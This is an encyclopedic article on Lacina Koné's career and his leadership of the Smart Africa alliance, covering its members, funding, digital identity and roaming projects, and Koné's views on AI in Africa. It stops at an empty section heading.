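# Lacina Koné: career and leadership of Smart Africa

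## Education and career before Smart Africa

Lacina Koné is an Ivorian engineer and technology executive who has been Director General and CEO of Smart Africa since March 2019. Seven African heads of state launched Smart Africa in 2013 as an alliance for digital development, and about forty states now belong to it. It aims to build a single digital market by 2030, in which digital services, identities and data work across African borders. Koné runs its permanent staff, the Secretariat, in Kigali. He still held the post in July 2026, when the organisers of a conference in Accra announced him as a speaker, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026).

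Few people outside Smart Africa have documented what Koné did before 2019. The fullest early account, Agence Ecofin's *Who is Lacina Koné, the new Director General of Smart Africa?* (2019), is a press release that the alliance wrote and the news agency reprinted. Most later biographies share a slightly different official text that reuses some of the release's phrases. The Broadband Commission's *Mr. Lacina Koné*, the World Bank's *Lacina Kone* and a biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, have whole sentences in common. All three state that Koné "validated" a "Polytechnique rank" at Brunel University, a phrase that has no meaning in English and is probably a word-for-word translation from French.

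The text has changed little over time. *Lacina Koné*, which Japan's development agency, JICA, published for an event, must date from May 2024 or later, because it mentions a board seat that he took up that month. It still credits him with "over 25 years' experience", the same figure as in the release of February 2019. The many websites that agree about his early career therefore count as roughly one source, though that is no reason to disbelieve the outline, which no other source contradicts.

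### Education

Koné earned a bachelor's degree in electronic engineering at Ajman University in the United Arab Emirates, a master's degree in data communication systems (how computers exchange data over networks) at Brunel University in the United Kingdom, and an MBA at George Washington University in the United States. The most complete official account is MWC Kigali's *Lacina Koné*, a speaker's biography for a telecoms conference in Rwanda. The 2019 release lists the same qualifications without naming the universities. The World Economic Forum's version of the standard text clarifies that the "Polytechnique rank" was his master's degree.

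Accounts differ on what Koné studied at Ajman. The e-Governance Conference's *Lacina Koné*, from a 2022 event, gives his degree as electrical engineering. The 2019 release and nearly every later text give it as electronic engineering, which is the safer reading because the two related fields are easy to confuse and most of the texts agree on it.

Some online profiles date the Ajman degree to 1993, but the official biographies give no year. The date is plausible, since the release gave his age as 52 in February 2019, which means he was born in 1966 or early 1967 and would have finished his first degree at about 26. The release also claimed more than 25 years of professional experience, which would have him working by early 1994. That leaves little time for a master's degree first, so either he studied at Brunel while working or the 25 years is rounded up. Agence Ecofin describes him as trilingual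 in French, English and Arabic, which fits a student from Côte d'Ivoire who went to university in the Gulf.

### Intelsat, Booz Allen Hamilton and Qualicom

According to the release, Koné spent most of his career in the United States, where his employers included Intelsat and Booz Allen Hamilton. Intelsat operates communications satellites and sells capacity on them to customers such as broadcasters and telephone companies. Booz Allen Hamilton is a consulting firm that does much of its work for government bodies. The official texts describe his positions at the two companies only as "high level" technical and managerial ones, and give no job titles, dates or projects.

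The same texts describe his expertise as telecommunications, satellites and "intelligent transport systems", meaning the electronics and software used for traffic control, ticketing and the like. The satellite expertise presumably comes from his time at Intelsat, and the transport expertise may come from Booz Allen Hamilton, which advised American transit agencies. Metro Magazine's *More consultant achievements in transit* describes one such job, in which the firm worked with Denver's public transport authority to compare bar codes, magnetic stripes and other technologies for tracking how much passengers used discount passes issued through employers and colleges. The article is evidence of the kind of work the firm did, but not that Koné worked on that project or any other.

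A draft biography on a Wikipedia talk page gives dates and job titles for Koné's years in the United States and names further employers. Its passage on Booz Allen Hamilton cites no source, and the official biographies do not confirm the added details. It is safer to leave them out until a more reliable source is found.

The third company, Qualicom, is much smaller. The release calls Koné its General Manager and describes it as an integrator of IT solutions, a contractor that combines equipment and software from various suppliers into a working system for a client. Devex's *Qualicom-ML SARL*, a directory entry in the company's own words, dates its founding to 2012 and lists its fields as computing, telecommunications and "finishings", apparently building work. Its managers also have backgrounds in electronic security, electricity and air conditioning. Qualicom has two legal entities, one in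 Abidjan with a share capital of 2 million CFA francs (about €3,000) and one in Bamako with half that. Share capital is no guide to turnover, but this was plainly a different sort of business from Intelsat. The entry does not mention Koné, so the evidence for his role there comes from Smart Africa's release and a report in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. The two describe the firm so similarly that both probably drew on the same material.

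### Adviser to the president and the prime minister

From 2011 to 2017, Koné advised President Alassane Ouattara on information and communication technologies. He then moved to the prime minister's office. The 2019 release describes his area of responsibility there as "the Digital Economy and IT Reform". The Broadband Commission lists it as "Digital Transformation and Public Reforms" and dates the post to 2017–2018. The two descriptions overlap, but IT reform is narrower than public reform.

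It is hard to establish what he achieved in those seven or so years. The United Nations' *Lacina Koné* calls his expertise "instrumental in shaping the country's agenda", and DPI Africa, a site on digital public infrastructure, credits him with "shaping policies that modernized public services", but neither statement names a policy or a service. The Wikipedia draft says that he contributed to the launch of national satellite broadcasting and to a national digital agenda, but its reference for this appears to be the DPI Africa profile, whose summary of his advisory work is the vague one quoted above. His background makes the claim believable but doesn't show that he contributed to either project.

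Specific outcomes are hard to attribute to Koné partly because he was an adviser. Ministers, regulators and parliament decide whether to follow an adviser's recommendations, and the decisions carry their names. Koné may well have had real influence in Abidjan. His posts are documented, but his biographies cite no decree, strategy document or colleague's account that would justify crediting him with a particular result.

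Sources differ on the dates of those posts and on where Qualicom falls in the sequence. DG Trésor's *Revue de presse sectorielle de Côte d'Ivoire n°6* (2019), the French embassy in Abidjan's weekly press digest, described him as the prime minister's adviser when he was appointed to Smart Africa. The New Times reported that he was running Qualicom at the time.

| Source | Adviser to the president | Adviser to the prime minister | Qualicom |
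|---|---|---|---|
| Agence Ecofin, February 2019 | 2011–2017 | "Previously", no dates | General Manager before his appointment |
| The New Times, February 2019 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Director General when appointed |
| DG Trésor, February 2019 | Formerly, no dates | When appointed | Not mentioned |
| Broadband Commission, 2021 or later | 2011–2017 | 2017–2018 | Not mentioned |
| JICA, 2024 or later | 2011–2019 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
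| MWC Kigali, 2024 or later | 2011–2019 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Koné most likely advised the president until 2017 and the prime minister until 2018, and was running Qualicom by the time Smart Africa appointed him. This agrees with the release, the newspaper and the dates in the Broadband Commission's text. Among the reports of February 2019, only the embassy's digest contradicts it. The digest summarized an earlier Agence Ecofin story, and a hurried writer could easily have described a former adviser as a current one. It is not known when Koné took charge of Qualicom, but he cannot have run it before he entered public service, because the company dates from 2012, a year after he began advising the president.

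Two later biographies, from JICA and MWC Kigali, also conflict with this sequence. Both have Koné advising the president until 2019, and neither mentions the prime minister. Their dates look like an editing error. The older official text describes him as adviser to the prime minister, "in charge of Digital Transformation and Public Reforms", and then adds his earlier post with the president. The JICA version gives the same portfolio but names the president instead of the prime minister, and it has a stray comma before the full stop, where the clause about the earlier post used to be. Somebody seems to have merged the two jobs and extended the dates to meet the Smart Africa appointment. Taken literally, the longer dates would mean that Koné was running a private IT contractor while advising the president on IT, and no source says that he did both at once.

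Later biographies omit Qualicom but keep Intelsat and Booz Allen Hamilton, and add honours from after 2019. This may simply reflect a preference for famous names, but readers of the standard text do not learn about the post he apparently held when Smart Africa chose him.

### Appointment to Smart Africa

The appointment is much better documented than anything before it. Smart Africa's Board, its highest body, met in Addis Ababa on 11 February 2019, on the sidelines of an African Union summit. The African Union's notice to journalists, *Press Conference of Smart Africa Secretariat* (2019), scheduled the meeting for 7.45 to 9.15 a.m. and a press conference for 10 a.m. at the Sheraton Hotel. The alliance was to announce its new Director General there, but the notice did not name him.

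Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chaired the meeting, The New Times reported. The guests included Houlin Zhao, who then headed the ITU, and President Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia, whose country Kagame cited as a model of digital development. The Board appointed Koné for three years. The reports don't include the Board's reasons for choosing him or the names of any other candidates. He had worked in the satellite industry and inside an African government, and he spoke three languages in wide official use on the continent, all of which were clearly useful for the post. One of his former employers, Intelsat, was already a "Gold" corporate member of the alliance, according to the release.

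The sources also differ slightly on Koné's title and on the body that elected him. The newspaper calls the post "Executive Director", his predecessor's title, while the African Union's notice and the release both use "Director General". DG Trésor reports that an executive committee elected him, but the notice and the release, which are closer to the event, both refer to the Board.

Koné succeeded Hamadoun Touré, a Malian engineer with a far larger international reputation. Touré had been Secretary-General of the ITU before he led Smart Africa, as The New Times' *Former ITU chief to head African technology alliance* reported at the time. He had led the Secretariat since it began work in January 2016, and according to the release, the alliance grew from 7 to 24 member states in those three years. It had also started several large projects, including an effort to end roaming charges between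 African countries. Much of this work was unfinished, and a fund for start-ups, for instance, had not yet reached its $500 million target.

The handover followed on Friday 15 February. *Minister Paula Ingabire welcomes Mr. Lacina Koné as the Director General* (2019), an account by Rwanda's ICT ministry (MINICT), does not name the city, but it was presumably Kigali, where the Secretariat has its offices. Ingabire, the ICT minister, was guest of honour. She compared Touré to a parent whose child is getting married and who keeps some duties afterwards, and asked him to keep bringing in partners. She told Koné that the member states expected much of him, and spoke of Africa becoming "one single digital economy".

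Koné thanked Kagame for the opportunity and argued that digital technology mattered to Africa because so many of its people were still poor. He said African leaders had to take responsibility for the change. "It is going to be tough, but we will make it," he said. He took up the post in March 2019.

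## Smart Africa's members, mandate and results under Koné

The alliance that Koné took over began with the Smart Africa Manifesto, which the heads of state of Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso adopted at the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali in October 2013. The first of its five principles is to put information technology at the centre of national development, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The manifesto also puts the private sector first, as Thelma Quaye, a director at the Secretariat, pointed out in *Thelma Quaye*, an interview from the University of Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme.

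African Union leaders endorsed the manifesto in January 2014, according to the 2024 directory profile *Smart Africa*. The endorsement did not make all their countries members of the alliance, which is a separate organisation with its own founding agreement. The two bodies are still closely linked. The African Union's *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018) describes Smart Africa as part of a scheme in which individual presidents champion infrastructure projects. An African Union commissioner co-chaired the Steering Committee with the ITU.

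For its first years the alliance relied on a host-country agreement with Rwanda. Two months after Koné arrived, the Steering Committee received a draft statute, according to *13th SteerCom of Smart Africa at the Transform Africa Summit, Kigali*, a note from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA. The eventual Smart Africa agreement, which Benin's government has published in French, covers legal status, members' commitments, disputes, ratification and withdrawal. Rwanda's parliament ratified it about ten years after the alliance began. Ingabire, the country's ICT minister, told TechAfrica News that the alliance needed a more formal basis because its membership was growing.

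### Who decides and who pays

Kagame chairs the Board. Its other members are the heads of state of the member countries, an African Union commissioner, the head of the ITU and representatives of companies and development partners, according to an official statement in allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The Steering Committee has a similar but lower-ranking membership, with ICT ministers in place of heads of state.

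In an organisation chart from Smart Africa (2025), companies with "platinum" membership have seats on the Board, and those with platinum or "gold" membership have seats on the Steering Committee. In about early 2019, platinum membership cost roughly $200,000 a year and gold $100,000, according to The New Times' *How Smart Africa secured operational budget*. Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, is among the companies that joined at platinum level. Quaye presents the arrangement as a way for companies to share their expertise. It also gives paying suppliers direct access to governments that may regulate them or buy from them, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody has abused that access.

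Member states did not pay at first. Rwanda gave $1 million towards the Secretariat in 2015, according to SAMENA Council's *Former ITU secretary-general to lead Smart Africa*. Two years later Touré, Koné's predecessor, persuaded the other governments to contribute at least $50,000 a year each. He told The New Times that "when people are not paying, they do not value it much."

When Koné's predecessor left, the alliance had $1.5 million in reserve and expected up to $4.5 million a year from its members. If each of the 24 member states paid only the minimum fee, governments would have supplied $1.2 million of the $4.5 million and companies the rest, nearly three-quarters. At the same minimum fee, the current 42 states would contribute $2.1 million.

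Donors pay for particular projects. France's development agency, AFD, gave €200,000 for work on common data protection rules, and the European Commission's *Global Gateway* (2024) announced a grant agreement with the alliance in December 2024. That month, Koné said the alliance's training arm, the Smart Africa Digital Academy, had $20 million over five years. That averages $4 million a year, almost as much as the whole alliance expected from its members in 2019.

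Koné has limited formal power over this work. The Board appoints the Director General and approves the blueprints, the non-binding policy documents that are Smart Africa's main product. It approved one on digital health in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Board Approves the Digital Health Blueprint* (2025). The Steering Committee considers policies and projects before the Board does. The Secretariat prepares the documents, negotiates with partners and carries out the other two bodies' decisions. Koné cannot make a government adopt a blueprint. Quaye expects regional blocs such as ECOWAS, the West African economic community, to enforce them.

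Koné's practical influence is probably greater than his formal powers suggest. The Board nominally has 42 heads of state, but only five attended the 2023 summit. When the alliance's ICT ministers met in March 2026, 19 countries sent representatives, 13 of whom were ministers. Busy politicians who meet rarely tend to depend on the permanent staff who write the proposals.

### Members and their commitments

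Smart Africa had 24 member states when Koné was appointed and 32 by May 2022, according to the Broadband Commission's *Smart Africa's Initiatives Towards Making Broadband Affordable in Africa*. We Are Tech Africa reported 40 in June 2024, and Agence Europe's *European Commission concludes an "administrative arrangement" with 'Smart Africa'* reported 41 that December. The official count reached 42 in November 2025, a net gain of 18 under Koné, and was the same in May 2026, when the alliance signed a cooperation agreement with Estonia.

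Africa News Agency's *Digital* reports 42 members "following six new accessions" at the ministers' meeting of 24 March. It gives the year as 2025, but Zhakata, in *Mavetera elected to lead Africa's ICT ministers*, puts the meeting on a Tuesday, which fits 2026. The total was already 42 four months earlier, so the six countries must have joined over a longer period. The announcement of Koné's July 2026 speech in Accra uses an old figure of 31 members.

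With 42 members, about a dozen African states remain outside, but the reports of the total do not name the countries on either side. Summit reports and signed declarations identify 22 states that have joined at some point:

- the seven founders
- Benin, Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Senegal and Togo
- the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo, Comoros, Eswatini, Madagascar, Tunisia, Zambia and Zimbabwe

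This list is too incomplete to show which countries are outside. Anyone who needs that information for a particular country should ask the Secretariat.

A government that joins Smart Africa agrees to pay an annual fee and meet the obligations in the founding agreement, which also allows it to withdraw. It is also supposed to lead a "flagship" project on a subject of its choice, but it does not have to follow the blueprints that other members sponsor or take part in their pilots. Membership is thus a fairly light commitment, so the growth from 24 to 42 members is better evidence of Koné's diplomacy than of digital integration.

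In *Africa's Future Depends on Digital Technology*, an interview with Nourou (2024), Koné explained how flagship projects work. A member state picks a subject, and the alliance writes a concept note and then a master plan. A pilot follows. If it succeeds, private companies take over and extend the service to a whole country or the continent. Benin, for example, championed the blueprint on digital identity, and Ghana championed the one on digital payments. In December 2024, Koné counted 34 initiatives under connectivity, innovation, transformation and acceleration. He did not say how many had reached the pilot stage or how many private companies had taken over.

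### The single digital market

The single digital market, Smart Africa's largest aim, faces legal obstacles as much as technical ones. *Creating Foundations for Africa's Digital Future*, a white paper from the Secretariat (Oyini Mbouna, Twagirayezu and colleagues, 2024), identifies more than 50 separate sets of national rules, weak institutions and a lack of trust between the parties to a transaction. Koné likewise told Nourou that regulation was a bigger problem than money.

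Payments are one part of the market. Koné said the alliance ran pilots in 2023 between Ghana and Togo and between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo to make transfers cheaper through channels such as mobile money. Payments between two African currencies cost more when they have to pass through euros or dollars, and central banks would have to agree on a way to avoid this.

Work on digital identity has gone further. The Smart Africa Trust Alliance (SATA) is a group of member states that have agreed in principle to recognise one another's digital identities. Koné gives the example of a Beninese customer who wants a SIM card in Côte d'Ivoire. At present the shop cannot easily tell whether a foreign identity card is genuine. Under SATA, the phone company would ask the registry in Benin to confirm that the document is valid, using a platform called the Smart Africa Data Exchange. Oyini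 Mbouna and colleagues stress that the platform would not store personal data centrally, so each state would keep control of its own records.

The first pilot covers Benin, Ghana and Rwanda. The white paper proposed using national electronic identity cards to check air passengers between Benin and Rwanda, and travellers at the land border between Ghana and Benin. Ghana and Benin do not share a border, however, so a traveller by road would cross two borders and pass through Togo, which is outside the pilot. Other possible uses, such as medical records, university degrees and company registrations, would come later.

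Progress has been slow. A continental identity platform was already a priority at the May 2019 Steering Committee meeting, and SATA followed at the 2023 summit. It had eight founding states according to Smart Africa's statement in The Guardian Nigeria's *5 Heads of States including a King, 44 ministers*, but six according to Biometric Update's *African countries reach data, digital ID interoperability deal to foster growth*. By the 2024 white paper, 14 states had signed, with a combined population of 194 million, or about 14% of Africa's. Oyini Mbouna (2025) reported in a presentation, *From Fragmentation to Trust*, that ministers from 16 countries supported SATA in May 2025.

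The alliance did not sign the pilot contract with Ascend Digital Solutions until November 2025. A month later, the three countries had not yet tested the system, according to TechAfrica News' *Smart Africa Partners Ascend Digital Solutions to Pilot Cross-Border Data Exchange Platform* (2025).

Koné describes the pilot in much stronger terms. In *The old Africa does not exist anymore*, an undated interview with Germany's development agency, GIZ, he called the 2030 goal "entirely realistic" and said the pilot had already shown it to be technically and politically achievable. When the interviewer objected that the pilot involved three countries out of more than 50, Koné replied that 18 more were in the process of joining, and that regional blocs in East and West Africa would move first and link up afterwards.

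Even if all 18 countries join, the total would be 21, half of Smart Africa's membership. It is also unclear whether joining means signing the SATA declaration or connecting to the exchange. A minister can sign the declaration quickly, but connecting requires a working national registry, compatible software and a legal basis for sending personal data abroad. Koné did not name the 18 countries or say which of these steps they had taken.

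There is little independent evidence on the pilot. The OpenID Foundation's *Sovereignty and Interoperable Digital Identity in DLDCs* (2025), a set of notes from a conference session in June 2025, recommended regional trials and cited Benin and Ghana as a model. That was five months before Smart Africa signed its contract, so the paper endorses the idea but does not show how well the exchange works. Neither Smart Africa nor anyone else appears to have published results, such as how many people's cards the system has checked or how often the checks fail.

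The evidence is better for the national systems that the exchange would connect. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) reports that organisations in Ghana can already use the national card system to verify identities, and that Rwanda's online service portal had processed more than 30 million requests by 2025. Two of the three countries therefore have substantial digital services. Before the pilot, however, Rwanda lacked a robust system of cryptographic keys and certificates for proving that a card is genuine, so its digital cards worked much like paper ones, according to a study reported by Biometric Update. Cross-border checks depend on such proof, though Rwanda may have fixed the problem since.

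Anna Sophie Herken, a managing director of GIZ, defended Koné's optimism in the same interview by pointing to Europe. The European Union spent years negotiating its latest law on digital identity, adopted it in 2024 and gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens a cross-border identity wallet. Integration can speed up once the foundations are there, but the EU set that deadline in binding law, which Smart Africa has no power to do. GIZ also funds Smart Africa, so Herken is not a neutral judge of its prospects.

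Smart Africa also faces possible competition from ADAPT, a separate programme for the African Continental Free Trade Area, the continent's trade agreement. Like SATA, ADAPT aims to connect identity, payments and data across borders. Smart Africa's white paper presented SATA as well placed to become the main platform for digital trade under the agreement. ADAPT is due to start in Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco selected for AfCFTA digital identity and DPI rollout*. None of those three large economies was among SATA's first 14 signatories. The two systems may be compatible, but governments with small technical staffs could well have to choose which to connect to first.

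On this evidence, "entirely realistic" is too strong. Smart Africa took more than six years to go from naming identity as a priority to hiring a company for a three-country trial. A working link among a few West African states by 2030 is plausible. A market covering most of the continent by then would require much faster progress and probably some binding regional law.

### Broadband and roaming

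Two older programmes have had more time to produce results. The first is the Smart Broadband 2025 strategy for wider and cheaper internet access. Koné's official biographies credit him with overseeing its "definition" but don't give its targets or results.

The target year has passed, and access is still poor. In the GIZ interview, Koné cited GSMA figures showing that 13% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live outside mobile broadband coverage, and that the "usage gap", the share who have coverage but do not go online, is 60%. The main reasons are the price of devices and a lack of digital skills. In 2023, 4G accounted for 31% of connections, and the GSMA expects 50% by 2030. Smart Africa controls neither the networks nor the price of phones, so these figures are not a fair measure of its strategy, but they do show that the strategy's purpose has not been achieved.

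Koné inherited the second programme, the One Africa Network, which aims to end roaming charges, the extra fees people pay to use their phones abroad. In February 2018, the Steering Committee had endorsed plans for a roaming hub to connect operators and a clearing house to settle the bills between them.

In December 2024 Koné told Nourou that roaming pilots had begun in East Africa, in countries including Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, and had spread west through recent agreements involving Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Togo and Benin. This is progress if operators have cut their prices, but he gave no figures for prices or call volumes. Nearly seven years after the committee endorsed the plan, the arrangements he described were still regional, and African travellers could not yet expect to "roam like at home", the programme's motto, across the continent.

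### Koné's present position

Koné's first three-year term should have ended in March 2022. If later terms were the same length, he would have needed a second renewal in March 2025. No Board announcement of either renewal is readily available. The Board very probably extended his mandate, since it has continued to work with him and official statements still call him Director General and CEO. Touré left after one term, but it is unclear whether the rules limit the number of terms or when Koné's current term ends.

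Koné was in office in the first half of 2026. He wrote to Zimbabwe's ICT minister as Director General on 27 March, after her election as chair of the alliance's council of ministers. In May he spoke for Smart Africa on its agreement with Estonia's development agency, as reported in TechAfrica News' *Estonia and Smart Africa Forge Partnership to Strengthen Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026). The latest dated evidence of him in the post is the July announcement in allAfrica for a conference on 22 and 23 September. There is no sign that he has left since, but this does not confirm that he was still in the post at the end of the year.

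Outside Smart Africa, Koné has been a member of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, an international body that promotes internet access, since 2019. He joined the board of the Partnership for Digital Access in Africa in May 2024, according to MWC Kigali. An older Broadband Commission biography also lists him on the advisory boards of two companies, Benya Capital in Egypt and Townlabour Technologies in the United States. It gives no dates for these seats, and the MWC Kigali text omits them, so he may have given them up.

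## Koné's work and views on artificial intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) was Smart Africa's first major document on artificial intelligence and came out two years into Koné's tenure. It advised governments on what to put in a national AI strategy and proposed some projects for the whole continent. Sedola, Pescino and Greene worked for GFA Consulting, a private firm. South Africa led the project as its flagship within the alliance, and Germany supported it through its development ministry and GIZ. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 is a separate document, which the African Union Commission drafted with its own working group.

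Koné signed one of the blueprint's two forewords, and President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the other. Koné wrote that no African country ranked among the ten likely to gain most from AI and automation, and that Africa "cannot and should not be left behind". He did not write or edit the blueprint itself. Its eight editors were a South African official, three academics from the University of Johannesburg, two GIZ employees and two members of Koné's staff. As head of the Secretariat, he presumably approved the project and had some say in its direction. The recommendations are the consultants' work, with advice from governments, companies and universities, so it would be wrong to quote them as his opinions.

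### What the blueprint recommended

Sedola and colleagues advise governments to work on skills, turning research into products, public-private cooperation, infrastructure and regulation. They also propose that African countries share investment funds, a data protection regulation and a "federated" cloud, which would link national data centres so that researchers and companies in one country could use computing capacity in another.

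Much of the document is about data. AI systems learn from examples, and few examples of African languages, crops or medical cases exist in digital form. The document recommends that governments treat such data as a public asset and share it. It cites Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan start-up that collects recordings of spoken Kinyarwanda and publishes them for anyone to use. With enough recordings, a farmer who cannot read could ask a computer for advice by voice.

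To manage the risks of AI, Sedola and colleagues prefer "soft" regulation, such as codes of conduct and technical standards, which governments do not enforce directly. They would pass new laws only where the market and soft rules cannot deal with a concern. Data protection is the main exception, and they urge countries without a data protection law to make one a priority. The harms they discuss are mostly discrimination caused by biased data, loss of privacy, inequality and lost jobs. They also repeat a United Nations panel's view that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. They mention cybercrime only in passing, and their chapter on governance does not consider whether AI could escape human control or help people build weapons. That was normal for a policy document written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

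One of the paper's smaller recommendations was to set up independent advisory councils on ethical AI, in individual countries and for the whole continent. Four years later, Smart Africa announced a continental council with a much broader and more commercial purpose.

### The Africa AI Council

The Africa AI Council was announced in February 2025 at a meeting on AI in Rabat, Morocco. It had no members yet, although Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* described the announcement as a launch. Smart Africa planned to consult governments and companies in Paris and Barcelona, then name 15 members at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali that April.

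Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and Qhala, a Kenyan company, were to help set up the Africa AI Council. The Gates Foundation gave Qhala start-up funding to help develop the Council's strategic plan, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. Qhala was also working on a toolkit for AI governance, an index of countries' AI skills and a plan for a pan-African research centre.

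The Kigali summit endorsed the Council, but Smart Africa did not name the members there. A month later, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a paper by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, noted that the Council still had no public agenda. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* reported that the Steering Committee also endorsed the Council at its 20th meeting, held in Kigali as well.

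Smart Africa then invited nominations by 12 September 2025. According to the news site iAfrica, the call was mainly for experts to join six working groups under the Council. Smart Africa later said that it had received more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities. It is unclear how many sought a seat on the Council itself. Smart Africa, the African Union Commission and the ITU ran the selection.

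The Board formally established the Council in November 2025, seven months after the date first planned for naming its members. The announcement, which allAfrica carried, lists seven ICT ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. It describes the other eight as "independent members":

- Paulin Basinga, Africa director of the Gates Foundation
- Karim Beguir, head of InstaDeep, an AI company that began in Tunisia
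- Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub
- Akua Gyekye, head of government affairs for Africa at Microsoft
- Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria and co-founder of the AI company Lelapa AI
- Walid Naffati, editor-in-chief of the Tunisian publication Tunisie Haut Débit
- Alex Okosi, head of Google in sub-Saharan Africa
- Yasser Shaker, head of the telephone company Orange in the Middle East and Africa

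The ministers come from all of Africa's main regions. South Africa, which led the 2021 blueprint, has no minister on the Council, though Marivate works in the country.

The Council has six themes: infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. In June 2025 Koné had described a slightly different list, which included algorithms and their cultural bias but not talent or investment. Bias may now come under data or governance, since the working groups for both cover ethics.

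The Council can only advise, and its recommendations, like Smart Africa's blueprints, will not bind governments.

### The Council's work so far

The Council first met in person in early March 2026, alongside Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden (2026) reported in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* that Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director for AI, had described progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but the article does not mention any decisions.

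It appeared in TechAfrica News, which is on friendly terms with Smart Africa. *Lacina Koné on AI, Connectivity and why Africa must lead itself* (Benamara, 2025) quotes Koné as saying that the alliance's partnership with the outlet gives Smart Africa "the control of the narrative". Given this relationship, the outlet would probably have named any decision Smart Africa had announced.

Smart Africa did announce a project at the same fair. MeetKai, a Los Angeles company, would help five African countries run "sovereign AI", meaning systems whose data, models and uses each government controls. The system would run on local computers, work in African languages and be used in health care, farming, education and public administration. We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai Launch Sovereign AI Infrastructure Pilot in Five African Countries* (2026) reported that the Council would oversee the pilot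 and that the partners would name the countries within weeks. No list of the countries is readily available.

The Council's role in the pilot is unclear. *Smart Africa and MeetKai Launch Five-Country Sovereign AI Pilot at MWC2026* (Benamara, 2026) describes the project as falling under the Council's "framework", which may mean less than oversight. Neither report explains how an advisory body would supervise a supplier, or how Smart Africa chose this one. Local hosting would reduce a government's dependence on foreign data centres, but the government would still depend on an American company for the software unless the contract let it maintain the system itself or switch to another supplier.

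More than a year after the announcement in Rabat, the Council's main public results were a list of members, one meeting and a pilot in five unnamed countries. No strategy, recommendations or minutes from the Council are readily available. It may have done work that it has not published, and a body with seven ministers was unlikely to move fast.

### AI as an opportunity

Koné has been consistently optimistic about AI. In African Business' *AI will benefit Africa more than any other continent* (2023), he argued that it would let people who had never been to school use digital services. He made a related argument about public services in June 2025 at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, saying that Africa had gained a billion people since 1980 while schools, hospitals and banks had not grown at the same rate. The transcript, IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa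 in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), comes from live captions and has some errors, but his point is clear enough.

Niger has too few doctors, especially in rural areas, so Koné suggested using AI there to diagnose patients and, if possible, to provide first aid remotely, according to Afrik21's *The future of digital technology and AI lies in Africa*. A patient with no doctor could gain more from imperfect software than a patient who already has a good doctor. But the patient must be able to get online, and Koné said in 2025 that only 46% of Africans used the internet. The software must also work in the patient's language, and someone must still treat the illness after it is diagnosed.

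The economic forecasts are much less reliable. In African Business' *Data is the new oil* (2025), Koné called AI a potential $2.9 trillion opportunity for Africa by 2030. That is roughly the continent's current annual output, and the article does not say whether the figure covers one year or several. We Are Tech Africa cites a McKinsey estimate of up to $1.2 trillion by 2030, and ITWeb Africa gives an industry forecast of up to $30 billion for sub-Saharan Africa. The three estimates may measure different things, but the largest is almost a hundred times the smallest, so none is much use for planning.

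In 2024 Koné told journalists that AI was "not essential in all sectors" and compared it to a co-pilot. At a forum in Xi'an, China, in July 2026, he said that AI amplifies human potential and does not replace people, according to China Daily's *Lacina Koné: AI amplifies human potential* (2026). The 2021 blueprint was more cautious about jobs and predicted that automation would displace some workers even if it created more jobs overall.

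### Languages, data and dependence

Koné is most specific about language. He told the same journalists in 2024 that large international companies would not come to Africa to develop technology in Wolof or Bambara, widely spoken in Senegal and Mali respectively, and that local start-ups should see this as a market. At the Internet Governance Forum, he argued that Africans should also do this work themselves because if outsiders train AI on African languages, their cultural biases will affect its users.

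His other main concern is foreign control. Wiaterek and colleagues quote his warning that failing to invest in AI would bring "an ever-increasing technological dependence on the United States and China". He advocates digital sovereignty, meaning that African states should control their own data, networks and digital rules. "African data must stay in Africa," he told African Business, noting that only 152 of the world's 8,000 data centres, just under 2%, were on the continent.

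The location of data is only part of the problem, though. A foreign company can own a data centre in Nairobi, and its home government may be able to demand access to the data stored there. Koné chose better wording in his later interview with GIZ, when he spoke of having "meaningful control" over data. Such control depends on contracts, laws and skilled staff as well as on buildings.

At the Internet Governance Forum, Koné also said that more than 1,000 African start-ups were downloading models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek every day and training them on servers outside Africa. He said that nobody could get the data back once it had gone into a model. He is broadly right that it is hard to remove specific information from a trained model, but he did not distinguish between the two companies' models. At the time, start-ups could use OpenAI's leading models only as an online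 service, so their data had to leave their own computers. They could download DeepSeek's models and run them on African servers if they could find enough computing power. Shared computing centres would therefore help start-ups using DeepSeek's models, but not those using OpenAI's leading models.

Koné is open to foreign involvement. He told GIZ that Africa was "not looking for a single patron" and wanted partners who would invest and share decisions. His dealings, which include German aid, an American supplier for the pilot and an appearance at a Chinese forum, fit this description. Having several suppliers gives a government some bargaining power, but a government without engineers who can replace the suppliers' systems could end up depending on all of them.

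### Ethics and danger

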